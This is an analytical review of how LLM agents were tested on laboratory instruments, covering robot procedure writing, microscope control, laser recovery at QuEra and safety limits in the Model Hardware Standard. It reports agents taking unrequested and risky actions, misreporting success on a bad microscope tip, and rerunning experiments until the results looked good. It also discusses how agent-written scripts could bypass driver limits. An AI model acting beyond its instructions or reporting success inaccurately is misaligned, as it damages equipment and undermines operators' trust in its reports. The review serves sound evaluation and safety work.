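*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write procedures for Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in arrays of vials. The user describes an experiment in plain language, and the agents work out the amounts, the arrangement of the vials and the order of the steps. Ordinary code then converts most of the result into a file the robot can run.

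The researchers used five experiments. The easiest was to prepare eight samples of naphthalene in methanol, which took six steps in the expert's version. The hardest was to follow reactions for 15 to 150 minutes, using timers and two arrays of vials. The researchers tested 20 configurations ten times on each experiment, for a total of 1,000 procedures. The configurations used either a single agent or several specialised ones, and ran on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini, or both. They also differed in whether the agents had tools for chemical calculations and in how the agents checked their work. If an agent asked a question, it received an automated instruction to use its best judgement.

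Two scores compared each procedure with the expert's. The F1 score combined precision and recall for the steps. The second score measured errors in the amount of each chemical in each vial:

nRMSE = √(average of (agent's amount − expert's amount)²) / (expert's largest amount − expert's smallest amount).

A low average error can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the expert's amounts range from 0 to 500 microlitres. The nRMSE is 0.03 if every amount is wrong by 15 microlitres, but also if 99 amounts out of 100 are exactly right and one is wrong by 150 microlitres. The small errors shift all the results a little, while the single large error means that one vial contains a different experiment from the one intended.

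The choice of model had the largest effect. When o3-mini replaced GPT-4o throughout the multi-agent configurations, the average nRMSE fell by 83%, to about 0.03. One request called for ethylene carbonate, added as a 1% solution. GPT-4o often treated the solution as the pure chemical and calculated the wrong amounts, while o3-mini interpreted it correctly.

But o3-mini did not always write better steps. Configurations with several agents had an average F1 of 0.80 when every agent used o3-mini, and 0.86 when only the agent that interpreted the request did. The first score was lower mainly because o3-mini often wrote steps that added water in several portions instead of one, which wastes time but can still produce the right mixture.

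Missing steps can do more harm. Agents left out the cooling step about half the time when the request did not mention it, but almost never when it did. They sometimes included a mixing step but chose a speed far from the expert's. In one experiment, a calculation tool returned the wrong concentration because an agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia".

### Self-checks and retrieved procedures

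Panapitiya and colleagues tested two ways for a model to review a finished procedure. A *guided self-check* asks the model about one kind of mistake in each of seven rounds: units, waiting times, the arrangement of vials, solvents, transfers between plates, the format of each addition, and unnecessary steps. An *unguided self-check* gives the model the instructions, the whole conversation and the procedure, then asks it to correct any mistake it finds. The model repeats this review until it finds nothing more to change, up to five times.

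Guided checks mainly improved the steps, reducing omissions and ordering errors. They consistently raised the F1 score of the configurations that used o3-mini throughout. Unguided checks were better at correcting amounts, reducing the nRMSE by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for every other type of agent. But they also lowered the F1 score below that of unchecked procedures, because the reviewing model added more unnecessary water steps. In one mixed configuration, guided checks also led to extra water steps, although one of the seven rounds is meant to remove them.

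The unguided check always used o3-mini, so some of the improvement in GPT-4o's procedures probably came from the stronger reviewer rather than the open-ended question. The stronger reviewer cannot explain all of it, because the error also fell by more than half when o3-mini reviewed procedures it had written. A second check by the same model therefore does catch careless mistakes, though it is much less likely to catch a misunderstanding that the writer and reviewer share.

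The researchers also gave the agents validated procedures from three similar earlier experiments in two of the configurations they tested. Both configurations used several agents and a mixture of the two models.

| Configuration | Change in F1 for all steps | Change in F1 for adding chemicals | Change in F1 for settings | Change in nRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calculation tools or self-checks | +0.044 | +0.040 | +0.036 | about 0 |
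| Calculation tools and guided self-checks | −0.024 | −0.034 | +0.002 | +0.028 (worse) |

Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that retrieved text can introduce irrelevant details or conflicting instructions, since an earlier procedure might, for example, use a different vial size. Another possible reason is that the guided checks already provided much of the examples' benefit, so the second configuration gained less from them but still had to process the extra text. The researchers tested neither explanation, and with only five experiments, part of the difference could be chance. The earlier procedures helped both configurations most with the settings in the experiment that used timers, where an example of the correct format may be especially useful. A laboratory that adds a library of old procedures to its agent should therefore rerun its tests with the self-checks switched on.

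Help from people had mixed effects too. When three data scientists and software engineers with little chemical knowledge answered the agents' questions, the steps for the simple and moderately difficult experiments were less accurate than when the software told the agents to use their judgement. Help from an expert on the robot improved most of the results, but the expert still overlooked several mistakes, including omitted stirring speeds and a command that set the speed to zero. These were small details in procedures whose chemistry looked right. A rule in ordinary code could have flagged every stirring step with a speed of zero.

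In the final tests, the robot's software loaded every file for the first four experiments but had occasional problems with the fifth. All five procedures that the expert had helped to write ran in a simulation, and the robot carried out the two simplest. The account of these robot runs includes no measurements of the vials' contents, so the runs show that the robot accepted and completed the instructions, but not that the mixtures were correct.

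### Operating an atomic force microscope

An atomic force microscope moves a very fine tip across a surface to measure its shape and friction. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) built a test called AFMBench around a real microscope. Of its 100 tasks, 56 are basic and 44 require more complicated procedures. One agent, which takes part in 66 of the tasks, writes Python code that controls the microscope, and another analyses the images. A planner decides which agent should handle each part of a task.

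All four models date from 2024, so their error rates reflect an early stage of the technology, but the kinds of error they made are still useful for designing new tests.

| Model | Total error rate | Most frequent errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | Faulty code (22%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | Giving work to the wrong agent (28%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | Faulty code (32%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | Faulty code (32%), giving work to the wrong agent (27%) |

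The 29% error rate for GPT-4o may be too low, because its separate kinds of error add up to 38% and Mandal and colleagues elsewhere give its success rate as 65%. GPT-4o still made the fewest errors by any of these figures.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result was unexpected because it had done better than the other models in earlier tests that asked questions about materials science. It also got 85% of the tasks that needed only the microscope's documentation correct, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. But it often confused the agent that runs the microscope with the one that analyses data, so it failed many tasks that combined several skills. Mandal and colleagues rebuilt the system with the Model Context Protocol and got similar results, which suggests that the original software did not cause the failures.

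This shows that a model can know a subject well and still operate an instrument poorly, though the two skills may be related. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the worst of the four models at using the documentation and also had the highest overall error rate. A laboratory can reasonably use a knowledge test to reject a weak model, but it should choose between strong ones by having them operate the equipment.

More worryingly, agents took actions they had not been asked to take. In one task, GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip, which can damage the tip or the sample. In another, it was asked to take an image and calculate the friction, but it added further actions. Mandal and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other models and call it "sleepwalking". They suggest that the models may act from memory instead of following the instruction, but they did not test this.

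Failures to follow instructions made up 15% of GPT-4o's results and 7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-4o may not have been worse at following instructions, because an agent can carry out an extra action only if its code works, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's code failed more often. Extra actions could therefore become more common as models get better at programming, unless they also get better at doing only what was requested.

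A test that checks only the final result can miss this problem, because an agent may take the right image after an unnecessary and risky movement. To detect it, the test has to compare every command with a list of what the task allows. Mandal and colleagues found these cases in their AFMBench error analysis because they counted working code that went beyond the instruction as an error.

Mandal and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by hiding the documentation for critical operations, such as aligning the laser and changing factory calibrations. They also limited the agents to documented functions and stopped them from installing software. When they tested this last restriction, the agent could not install an extra Python library when asked. Hiding a manual page is weaker than blocking the command, because a model may have seen the command in training or may guess it from similar ones. Hiding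 documentation also would not have prevented the extra tip movement, since moving the tip is a general operation that agents need. The team decided against requiring human approval for risky actions because waiting would slow the experiments.

*LabOSBench* later tested agents on a similar instrument, a simulated scanning probe microscope. GPT-5.5 completed 11 of the 14 subtasks in both attempts. It failed the other three both times: aligning the laser, centring the spot on the light sensor and bringing the probe towards the surface, which is when a real tip can crash. Comparing the two tests does not show how much models improved, because GPT-5.5 worked through a screen while the earlier agents wrote code.

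### Rare damage and faulty equipment

These tests can show which of several agents does better on the same tasks and which mistakes recur. They are far too small to show that damage is rare. With three trials of each task, AFMBench gives about 198 trials per model in which an agent could control the microscope. Even if none had caused damage, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% per task, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a laboratory running 20 such tasks a day would have about two damaging incidents a week. The 1,000 procedures in *AutoLabs* do not help estimate the rate, because most of them never moved a robot.

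The tests also provide little evidence about how agents perform with worn or faulty equipment. If a worn syringe delivers 5% too little liquid, a procedure can match the expert's exactly and still produce the wrong mixture. A blunt microscope tip makes narrow features look wider, so an agent can analyse the image correctly and still report the wrong width. *LabOSBench* acknowledges that its simulators leave out hardware delays, uncertain calibration and the ways real laboratories fail. A spill is an extreme case because the robot may have no sensor to detect it, and the agent may carry on with the next step.

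Researchers could test some of this by deliberately introducing faults. They could change a calibration value slightly, fit a used tip or leave a bottle nearly empty, and record whether the agent detects the fault before it reports a result. As in tests of monitoring agents, some runs should contain no problem to report. Such tests are affordable on a liquid-handling robot because they can use water and cheap samples. Nobody would deliberately create a fault in an expensive detector or a hazardous reaction, so evidence about the damage such faults could cause has to come from simulation, the design of the equipment and records of long use.

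## Trials on real instruments reported by their developers

An agent running real equipment has to deal with drifting lasers, foaming samples and jammed motors, which simulators mostly leave out. In August 2026, several laboratories and companies reported trials on real equipment at the same time, because they had all been testing a new way to connect agents to instruments.

### The Model Hardware Standard

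On August 27, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) to laboratories and manufacturers that apply for access. MHS began as a collaboration with Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. It works with any company's language model and builds on the Model Context Protocol, according to *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026).

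An MHS driver offers a few simple commands. A *read* command gets a value, such as a temperature, and a *write* command sets one. Each device also provides a description of itself in a common format, so an agent can find the device on the network.

The driver stores facts that usually exist only in a paper manual or an operator's memory, such as the weight of a robot arm. The user writes these facts in plain language, or an agent interviews the user and fills them in. The driver uses these entries to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces.

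The agent can then control the device by making a tool call through the Model Context Protocol, typing a command at the command line, or writing a code file that chains commands for several devices. Code files suit long jobs and jobs that need reactions faster than the model can reason. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to check how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the controls. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

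The limits protect an instrument only if they are entered correctly. If a user enters a top speed of 15,000 revolutions per minute for a centrifuge whose rotor tolerates 10,000, the driver will enforce the wrong number. A description, such as the weight of a robot arm, helps a model plan a movement but doesn't stop a bad one. Manufacturers such as Tecan, which makes liquid-handling robots, are adding MHS support to their products. If they also supply the limits, users will have fewer chances to get them wrong.

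All three control routes should pass through the same limits. Putting the limits in the driver achieves this if the agent cannot bypass the driver or rewrite the entries. Outsiders could not check this at launch because the specification was not public. The software company noze, which summarized the partners' reports in *Model Hardware Standard*, found no official repository on August 29, and no licence, conformance tests or written security model. A later paper, *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026), still referred to the standard as previewed. Anthropic plans to make it open source after the preview and to publish safety findings with it.

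Anthropic claims that MHS cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and the pilots partly support this. At Carnegie Mellon University, writing the drivers and the software that coordinates them took about eight hours. A doctoral student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in less than a week. At Janelia, where one microscope had needed seven manufacturers' programs, adding a camera now takes minutes instead of days. Laboratories still have to find out how the combined system fails, even if connecting the instruments takes only a day.

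### QuEra's laser

QuEra builds quantum computers that use lasers to control individual atoms. Feedback electronics hold each laser's frequency steady to roughly one part in a trillion. If a vibration or temperature change pushes the laser too far, the electronics lose control of it and the computer stops. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore it.

The laser can settle at several frequencies, and it looks stable even at the wrong ones. To recover from a large jump, the operator has to turn a coarse control until the laser leaves the wrong frequency, turn it back gently to capture the right one, and compare the wavelength with an absolute reference.

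Four specialists had already written a recovery script by hand. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), writing it took them two to three weeks, and the script covered only the failures they had thought of. noze reports that the writing took several months, and that the script worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

QuEra then gave Claude control of a test system worth about $0.7 million. Four instances of Claude took turns. One proposed a change to the script, one wrote it, one ran it on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to try next. They repeated the cycle hundreds of times overnight. By morning, the script worked 96% of the time and took about six seconds. Unlike the old script, which followed the same steps every time, the new one reads the instruments first and its next steps depend on the readings, so it makes only one or two adjustments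 for a small drift.

For the final test, the script ran without the agent. The team caused seven kinds of disturbance 100 times each, for example by blocking the beam or shaking the equipment, and gave the script no information about what had happened. The script recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials. The easier recoveries took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds and the hardest about 10 to 14. In the other five trials, the script correctly reported failure, and it never identified a wrong frequency as the right one.

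Five failures in 700 trials is a rate of 0.7%. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate with this mix of disturbances is about 0.2% to 1.7%. But QuEra traced all five failures to a single condition in the test equipment, so the trials were probably not independent, and the real uncertainty is larger.

The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of disturbances. If all five failures came from the same kind of disturbance, the script failed 5% of the time on that kind, with an interval of about 1.6% to 11%. It would then fail more often than the average on a laser that mostly suffered from that disturbance. According to noze, the development run and the final test also used the same set of disturbances, so the test shows how the script handles familiar faults, not new ones.

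The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency by itself 43 times during the pilot, in a laboratory where people were walking around, and the software recovered it every time. This sample is smaller and compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, but nobody chose these faults. Some may have occurred while the laboratory ran an earlier version of the script.

QuEra next asked the agent to tune the feedback electronics, which have 12 settings that affect one another. The agent tried roughly 12,500 combinations, and software reversed any change that made the electronics lose the laser. With the final settings, the laser ran for about 19 hours without dropping out. It had previously dropped out 1.6 times an hour, which would have meant about 30 dropouts over the same period. The improvement is therefore real, but the run was too short to rule out an average of one dropout every six hours.

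The team checked this result unusually well. A specialist tuned the same laser from scratch without seeing the agent's settings, and the team compared the two sets of settings on an instrument the agent had not used for tuning. The results matched except near 220 kHz, where the specialist's settings added noise and the agent's suppressed it roughly a thousandfold. The agent could not have produced this result by exploiting a flaw in its measure of success. However, the comparison involved only one specialist and one laser.

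People still contributed a lot. More than once, a laser engineer stopped the agent from pursuing a plausible but wrong idea. The agent could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment, and some experiments stalled all night because it was waiting for approval. Engineers reviewed its work, but they cannot have examined every overnight change before it reached the laser.

According to the technical account, an ordinary program recovers from the real faults. QuEra has tested this recovery only on the test system and plans to test it on live machines later. The company's press release, QuEra (2026), instead credits the AI agent with the recovery and claims that operators now need little or no expert guidance.

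### Bubbles at Genentech and six faults at Carnegie Mellon

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. The agent coordinated a liquid-handling robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader, which measures the colour of many small samples. The agent had to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a more viscous solution of the protein bovine serum albumin.

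The agent settled on flow rates of about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution. Genentech's experts considered both values reasonable. The agent also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid.

The agent handled bubbles badly. Bubbles distort the volume that the robot draws up and interfere with the optical measurement. When they caused an error, the agent tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. R&D World reports that the agent had mistaken the errors for software failures. After people explained the cause, it moved to a clean well and mixed less, and it continued this way for the rest of the run. Genentech saved the lesson as a reusable instruction.

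A limit of one retry in a well after an error could have prevented this, because the software would have stopped the agent without having to detect bubbles. Operating limits would not have helped, since every retry used a permitted speed in a permitted place. The retry limit would sometimes stop a harmless retry, but that does far less harm than spoiling a sample.

In a trial by Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes laboratory automation software, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robotic arm was holding. The system looked for other connected devices and messaged a person to propose spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. The camera gave the system direct evidence of a physical problem, which an error code from a pipetting robot may not provide.

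At Carnegie Mellon, an agent ran a liquid-handling robot, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras. The researchers created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond and an active emergency stop. In all six, the system blocked the command before anything moved.

The researchers chose six clear-cut faults, not a random sample of all possible faults, so the result does not establish how often the system misses faults in general. It is easier to detect that a device is not responding than that a plate sits two millimetres out of place or holds the wrong liquid. Even if the six had been a random sample, the share of faults that the system misses could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. The test is best read as six separate checks that worked. Repeating each one a hundred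 times would show how reliable those checks are, but not how the system handles other faults.

The Carnegie Mellon agent also made a scientific decision while measuring how a response changes with the dose of a substance. The highest doses exceeded the range of the measurement, and the fitted curve had an R² below 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). Without human intervention, the agent discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, ran the experiment again and accepted the second result.

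Saturation was a good physical reason to repeat the experiment. But an agent that repeats experiments whenever the curve fits poorly, and stops when it fits well, will eventually accept a result that looks good by chance. The log should therefore include every discarded run and the reason for discarding it, and the final report should include the number of discarded runs.

### A microscope whose tip nobody can see

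*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder case from Boston College than the bubbles, which a person standing beside the robot could see. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a fine metal tip extremely close to a surface and measures the small electric current between them. The image depends on the arrangement of the last few atoms on the tip. Nobody can observe these atoms during an experiment, so physicists have to judge the tip by the images it produces.

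If the tip is poor, the physicist applies a voltage pulse or gently pushes the tip into the surface. Either can sharpen the tip, blunt it or make it pick up a cluster of atoms, and nobody can predict which. In one run, the agent applied two pulses, each of 5 volts for one millisecond, and the first made the tip worse while the second improved it.

The agents worked through a harness called Quailbot, which gave them commands to read a value, set it, change it gradually or start a named action. The harness rejected any change that the operator had not enabled. After every permitted change, it automatically took the relevant measurements and returned them to the agent, so the agent did not have to request them.

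The physicists first taught the agent how to condition a tip and how to tell a dirty surface from a damaged tip. The agent recorded these lessons in files that it used in later runs. The physicists then tested it on iron telluride at 4.5 kelvin, about −269 °C.

To measure the results, Cheng and colleagues used the fact that a regular crystal produces four bright spots in a Fourier transform, which shows the repeating patterns in an image. They calculated

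BraggZ = ¼ Σ (*S*ᵢ − *B*)/*D*,

where *S*ᵢ is the brightness of spot *i*, *B* is the median brightness of the background and *D* measures how much the background varies. If the background is 10, its variation is 2 and every spot has a brightness of 50, BraggZ is 20. The first unaided run began at about that level, 20.7, and ended at 295.4.

| Condition | Did the agent know of the problem? | What the agent did | Outcome |
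|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately spoiled tip | Not applicable | Adjusted its plan after two unexpected images | Tip ready in 71 minutes |
| Jammed positioning motor, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Made short moves and checked each one | Tip ready in 116 minutes |
| Jammed positioning motor, GPT-5.4 mini | Yes | Commanded moves of up to 3,000 steps | Tip not ready |
| Jammed positioning motor | No | Blamed the glue around the crystal and commanded longer moves | Tip ready after the operator explained the jam and raised the motor voltage |
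| Bent tip | No | Suspected a second point on the tip, then stopped | Tip not ready, even after an expert took over |
| Dirty area of the sample | No | Suggested replacing or reshaping the tip | Tip ready 29 minutes after the operator rotated the sample |

The first two runs succeeded without any human messages after the start. With only two attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. The other runs are more informative because they show how an agent can notice a problem and still misunderstand it.

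In the undisclosed jam, for example, the agent assumed that the motor had carried the tip off the crystal and onto the glue that held it, so it commanded longer moves. Later analysis of the images showed that the tip had hardly moved, travelling only about 6.5 nanometres in 6,000 steps. The agent eventually recognised that it knew how many steps it had commanded but not how far the tip had gone. If the motor had come free during one of the longer moves, the tip could have travelled much farther than intended. As with the slipping coupling described earlier, a position sensor or software that compares images from before and after each move would have revealed the problem.

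The bent tip is weaker evidence against the agent, because the agent had no camera pointed at the tip and the available measurements may not have been enough to identify a bend. The agent did make one clear mistake early in that run, when it reported that the atoms were visible and the operator disagreed. A laboratory that accepted the agent's report would have started measuring with a bad tip.

In the bent-tip and undisclosed-jam runs, the agent chose among explanations it had learned during training, such as a dirty surface or a tip with two points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that tests should include unexpected conditions and measure whether an agent recognises that it needs help. They also point out that a standard such as MHS can expose only the sensors an instrument has, so it cannot reveal the shape of the tip.

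### Checking actions that go through a screen

As mentioned earlier, when an agent controls an instrument through its screen, a range check can't show what a mouse click will do. Leutner, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built AgentKerr in Mainz, Germany, and describe it in *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab*. It avoids this problem by not letting the agent control the mouse.

The system operates a microscope that shows magnetic patterns on a surface. The researchers use it to study skyrmions, which are small, stable whirls of magnetisation. A neural network trained on skyrmion images finds each skyrmion and calculates its position, size and shape about 30 times a second. The agent bases its decisions on these measurements because language models do not always interpret such images reliably.

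To change a magnetic field, the agent requests a value. Ordinary software compares the value, the size of the step and the duration of the pulse with fixed limits. If all three are within the limits, another program replays recorded mouse and keyboard actions with the new value filled in, then reads the screen to confirm the result. The researchers call the division between agent and instrument a *trust boundary*. Code that the agent writes must also pass through it, so the agent cannot avoid the limits by writing a script.

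This gives a screen-operated instrument much the same protection as one with a programming interface, but it still depends on the recorded actions. If the manufacturer moves a button in an update, a safe request could lead to a click in the wrong place, and the screen check would detect the error only afterwards.

In the run Leutner and colleagues describe, the agent had no procedure to follow and turned striped magnetic patterns into round skyrmions. At the seventh step, one of its pulses destroyed the skyrmions. The pulse was within the limits, which protect the equipment but not the pattern being studied. The agent created new skyrmions and continued.

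Leutner and colleagues describe this run as representative and their system as work in progress. They used three models, including GPT-6 Astra, but give no success rates and report no attempts to break through the boundary. Their trial shows that the design works in practice, but the claim that it is secure rests mainly on the reasoning behind it.

### Twenty-six days in an incubator

A long unattended run can be misleading evidence of an agent's reliability if other software performed most of the tasks. Sadler, Graham and Worley at the University of Virginia built Pupavision, a camera system for finding out when each fruit-fly larva in an experiment forms its pupal case. People usually check by eye every few hours, including at night. Pupavision takes a picture every ten minutes and costs $45 to $75 in parts.

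An ordinary program on a small computer beside the flies takes the pictures, and the operating system restarts it if it crashes. Once a day, a Claude agent on the same computer checks the age of the newest picture, the free disk space and the network connection, and repairs what it can. A separate service messages a researcher's phone if the computer stops sending its heartbeat signal.

One run lasted 26 days and produced about 3,580 pictures. The agent was logged out for 11 of those days, and the camera kept working without it. The run is therefore good evidence for the design and the ordinary program, but weak evidence for the agent. One picture every ten minutes for 26 full days would make 3,744, so about 4% are missing unless the first and last days were short.

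Sadler and colleagues adopted this design after a failure. In an earlier version, the program that saved pictures depended on the live video service. Someone stopped that service while working on something else, and the system recorded nothing for 51 hours before anyone noticed, missing about 306 pictures at one every ten minutes. A heartbeat with a 30-minute limit would have reduced the loss to a few pictures if someone had answered the alert promptly.

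The agent was more useful for building and improving the system. It traced dark night-time pictures to the camera's video compression and switched to uncompressed images. It also wrote the program researchers use to mark the pupae they want to follow. Fully automatic detection was not reliable enough, so the researcher now draws a box around each pupa in a late picture, and software works backwards to find when the pupa first appeared.

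The timing is less exact than the interval between pictures, because the software uses only those taken between 8:30 a.m. and 8 p.m. It leaves out the infrared night pictures because they look different. If a larva changes at midnight, the software has to estimate the time from pictures taken hours apart. Sadler and colleagues have not yet compared the software's estimates with an expert's.

The developers also point out that the access that lets the agent repair the system could let it damage the system, by stopping the camera or changing the analysis. They recommend keeping the original pictures where the agent cannot alter them, replacing its broad permissions with a few specific maintenance commands, and having people review any change to code that produces a measurement. The prototype does not yet have any of these safeguards.

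### Should the agent stay in control or write a script?

In the trials, agents either stayed in control while the experiment ran or wrote a program that then worked without them.

| Trial | What made decisions during the reported result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra, laser recovery | A script written by an agent | 695 recoveries in 700 tests, and 43 in 43 natural faults |
| QuEra, laser tuning | An agent, which then left the settings fixed | No dropouts in about 19 hours |
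| Carnegie Mellon | An agent, with checks before movement | Six of six chosen faults blocked |
| Tunnelling microscope | An agent, with measurements after each change | Two unaided successes, and several misread faults |
| AgentKerr | An agent, within fixed limits | One detailed run |
| Pupavision, taking pictures | An ordinary program | 26 days, 11 of them without the agent |

A script has large practical advantages over an agent. It responds the same way to the same readings, so a team can test it hundreds of times and expect the results to hold until the equipment changes. It also works without a network connection and reacts faster. QuEra's script finishes its easiest recoveries in about a second, while a model may take longer than that to choose its first action.

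People can also read a script before using it, but a recovery program with hundreds of special cases is hard to review, and the reviewer may rely on the test results instead. The reviewer should at least confirm that every command goes through the driver's limits, that no loop can run forever and that the script stops when it cannot confirm success. QuEra's script does stop in that case, which may matter more than the difference between 99% and 99.5%.

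A script, however, handles only the faults its author foresaw. Suppose a laser suffers 1,000 faults, 950 of them familiar. A script that recovers 99.3% of the familiar ones will fail on about 7. If it cannot handle any of the other 50, most of its failures will come from kinds of fault that never appeared in the test.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a scripted sequence cannot condition a microscope tip, because the same pulse can have opposite effects. This is true of a script with fixed steps, but less convincing for one that uses each image to choose the next step, as QuEra's script does with its laser. As Cheng and colleagues mention, other groups had already automated tip conditioning with image classifiers and trained control programs. An agent is most useful when the readings fit no situation that the programmers anticipated.

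Agents also made their worst diagnoses when the fault was unfamiliar. The agent at Genentech treated foam as a software problem, and the one at Boston College treated a jammed motor as a tip in the wrong place. Both chose an action that could make things worse. An unfamiliar fault is therefore a good reason to consult an agent, but not to give it more freedom.

The trials suggest dividing the work between a tested script, an agent and people. The script handles familiar faults and confirms each recovery by measurement. If it fails or does not recognise the fault, it puts the equipment in a safe state. The agent can then examine the readings, run a few harmless tests and propose a cause, but a person decides on any larger action. If the same fault returns, the agent can write a new version of the script, which the team tests before replacing the old one.

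noze sees the same pattern in all the published pilots, with the agent producing a fixed program and then leaving. This goes too far. QuEra still keeps the agent in its tuning procedure, although it plans to turn that into a script. In the University of Washington pilot, an agent watches the growth curves of a DNA-copying reaction and decides when to stop it. For that job, a person could probably write a fixed rule once the agent has shown which curves matter.

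### What the developers chose to test and publish

Besides choosing the task, developers decide when a trial ends and which trials they publish. Each choice can make the agent look better, even if everyone is honest. If an agent has a 30% chance of succeeding at any given task and a team tries it on ten, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the team publishes only one success, readers cannot tell this agent from one that nearly always succeeds.

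The MHS pilots are especially vulnerable to this problem. Anthropic chose the early partners and published their results to announce its own standard. QuEra sells the computers whose reliability it describes. The results of many pilots also include how fast the work went but not how often it failed. The Carnegie Mellon experiments, for example, ran about three times faster than before, but speed does not make an experiment safer, and it leaves people less time to notice a fault.

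Some results also differ between accounts. QuEra reports that tuning cut the laser's noise by a factor of five, while noze reports a tenfold improvement, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, on the measure the agent was optimising. Both may be correct, since they seem to describe different quantities. According to noze, Tetsuwan's predictions of pipetting precision beat the manufacturer's in 31 of 45 runs, with a *p*-value of about 0.001. That value is harder to reconcile with the win count, because a standard two-sided sign test gives about 0.016 if the other 14 runs were losses. Several of the 14 would have to be ties for the lower value to be right.

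Several developers published failures, which makes their accounts more believable. Genentech described the bubbles, QuEra described an agent that could not diagnose hardware, and Cheng and colleagues reported more trouble than success. Cheng and colleagues also plan to release the agent's records from July 15 to 27, 2026, so other researchers can look for runs that received little attention. However, these failures mostly wasted time and samples, and a company has much less reason to announce that an agent destroyed equipment such as a laser.

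The stopping point matters most when the agent or its developers decide that the work is finished. The agent at Boston College declared success even though the tip was bent, and the one at Carnegie Mellon accepted its own second curve. The best protection is a measure of success that the team sets beforehand and the agent cannot influence, such as readings from the separate instrument QuEra used to compare laser settings.

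A laboratory can get stronger evidence with little extra work. The team freezes the script or the agent's configuration, fixes the number of runs in advance and publishes all of them. A colleague who did not build the system chooses the faults and keeps them secret until the test. In a trial like QuEra's, that colleague could keep one or two kinds of disturbance out of development and use them only in the final test. The success rate would probably be lower than 99.3%, but it would include how the system responds to faults it was not prepared for.

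## Observation of agents in routine laboratory use

A developer's trial usually involves one team that knows its system well. At a synchrotron, by contrast, visiting groups take turns on the same beamline, and staff, graphical programs and automatic procedures may send commands to the same motors. One group's agent can disturb another's scan, leave a detector where the next group does not expect it, or save a note that misleads later users.

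Du and colleagues have written the fullest account of agents in routine laboratory use. They draw on several systems in use at the Advanced Photon Source in 2026, but they mostly recommend practices and do not count successes and failures.

### A scan at the nanoprobe

The facility's hard X-ray nanoprobe makes images with a very narrow beam. In one session, a user had coarse images of a device crossed by a diagonal boundary and asked for a fine scan around the boundary's centre. The agent examined the images, fitted the line *y* = −2045 − 0.58*x* to the boundary and took *x* = 1000, *y* = −2624 as its centre. It then requested the scan with a single tool call.

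Software can check that this point is within the stage's range, but not that it is on the boundary. A scan in the wrong place would not damage the equipment but would waste beam time, so the user has to compare the point with the image.

The agent's basic tools can take coarse and fine scans, identify objects in an image, convert data into a picture and run Python code. Each scan tool carries out the low-level steps, such as motor movements, in a fixed order, so the agent cannot skip one. Staff can still access individual devices for diagnosis and setup.

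Longer procedures are stored as *skills*, written instructions that the harness loads only when the agent needs them. One skill covers how to search a sample for a feature, and another covers how to focus the X-ray lens. Du and colleagues require any script in a skill to use the same tools as the agent, because a script that sent commands straight to EPICS would bypass the tools' limits.

The tool that runs Python code could open the same bypass. They therefore suggest a separate network gateway that lets agents read a chosen set of values and write only to those that a task requires. Changing the agent's code cannot remove this restriction, which works only if the agent's computer has no other route to the instrument.

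### Locks on busy devices

A lock inside the harness stops one agent from sending two conflicting commands, but it does not stop a second user from sending a command that conflicts with the agent's. Du and colleagues want every program that can change an instrument, including graphical interfaces and notebooks, to share one lock. The shared lock would record its owner, expire safely if the owner's program crashes, and let an operator revoke it.

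The tool server BAIT MCP can work with dozens of the facility's beamlines because they share a common software template. It sends every request to Bluesky's queue server, which runs scans one at a time. Reads run in the background, so an agent can check a temperature during a scan. Changing a value needs the same single slot as a scan, so the queue server rejects the change until the scan ends.

The queue server cannot detect a command sent directly to EPICS, or a person moving a motor by hand. BAIT MCP also has no approval gate, because Du and colleagues expect the harness to provide one. If a user connects a harness without one, the agent can move hardware with no human review.

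If the connection drops and an agent gets no response to its request for a long scan, the scan may still have started, and a second request could expose the sample twice. Du and colleagues advise that, before repeating any request, the harness should query the instrument's server to find out what happened.

### Logs and shared lessons

People who share an instrument often need to find out who changed a setting. Du and colleagues recommend a searchable log that records each caller, tool, argument and result, as well as the state of the lock and any operator override.

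An agent also keeps what a visitor taught it after the visitor leaves. An earlier agent that Vriza and colleagues built for the nanoprobe and a robotic synthesis platform stored people's corrections and retrieved them in later work, which saves staff from explaining the same procedure repeatedly. But a correction that suits one sample can be wrong for another. For example, "use a longer exposure" might improve the image of a metal film but destroy the next group's protein crystal.

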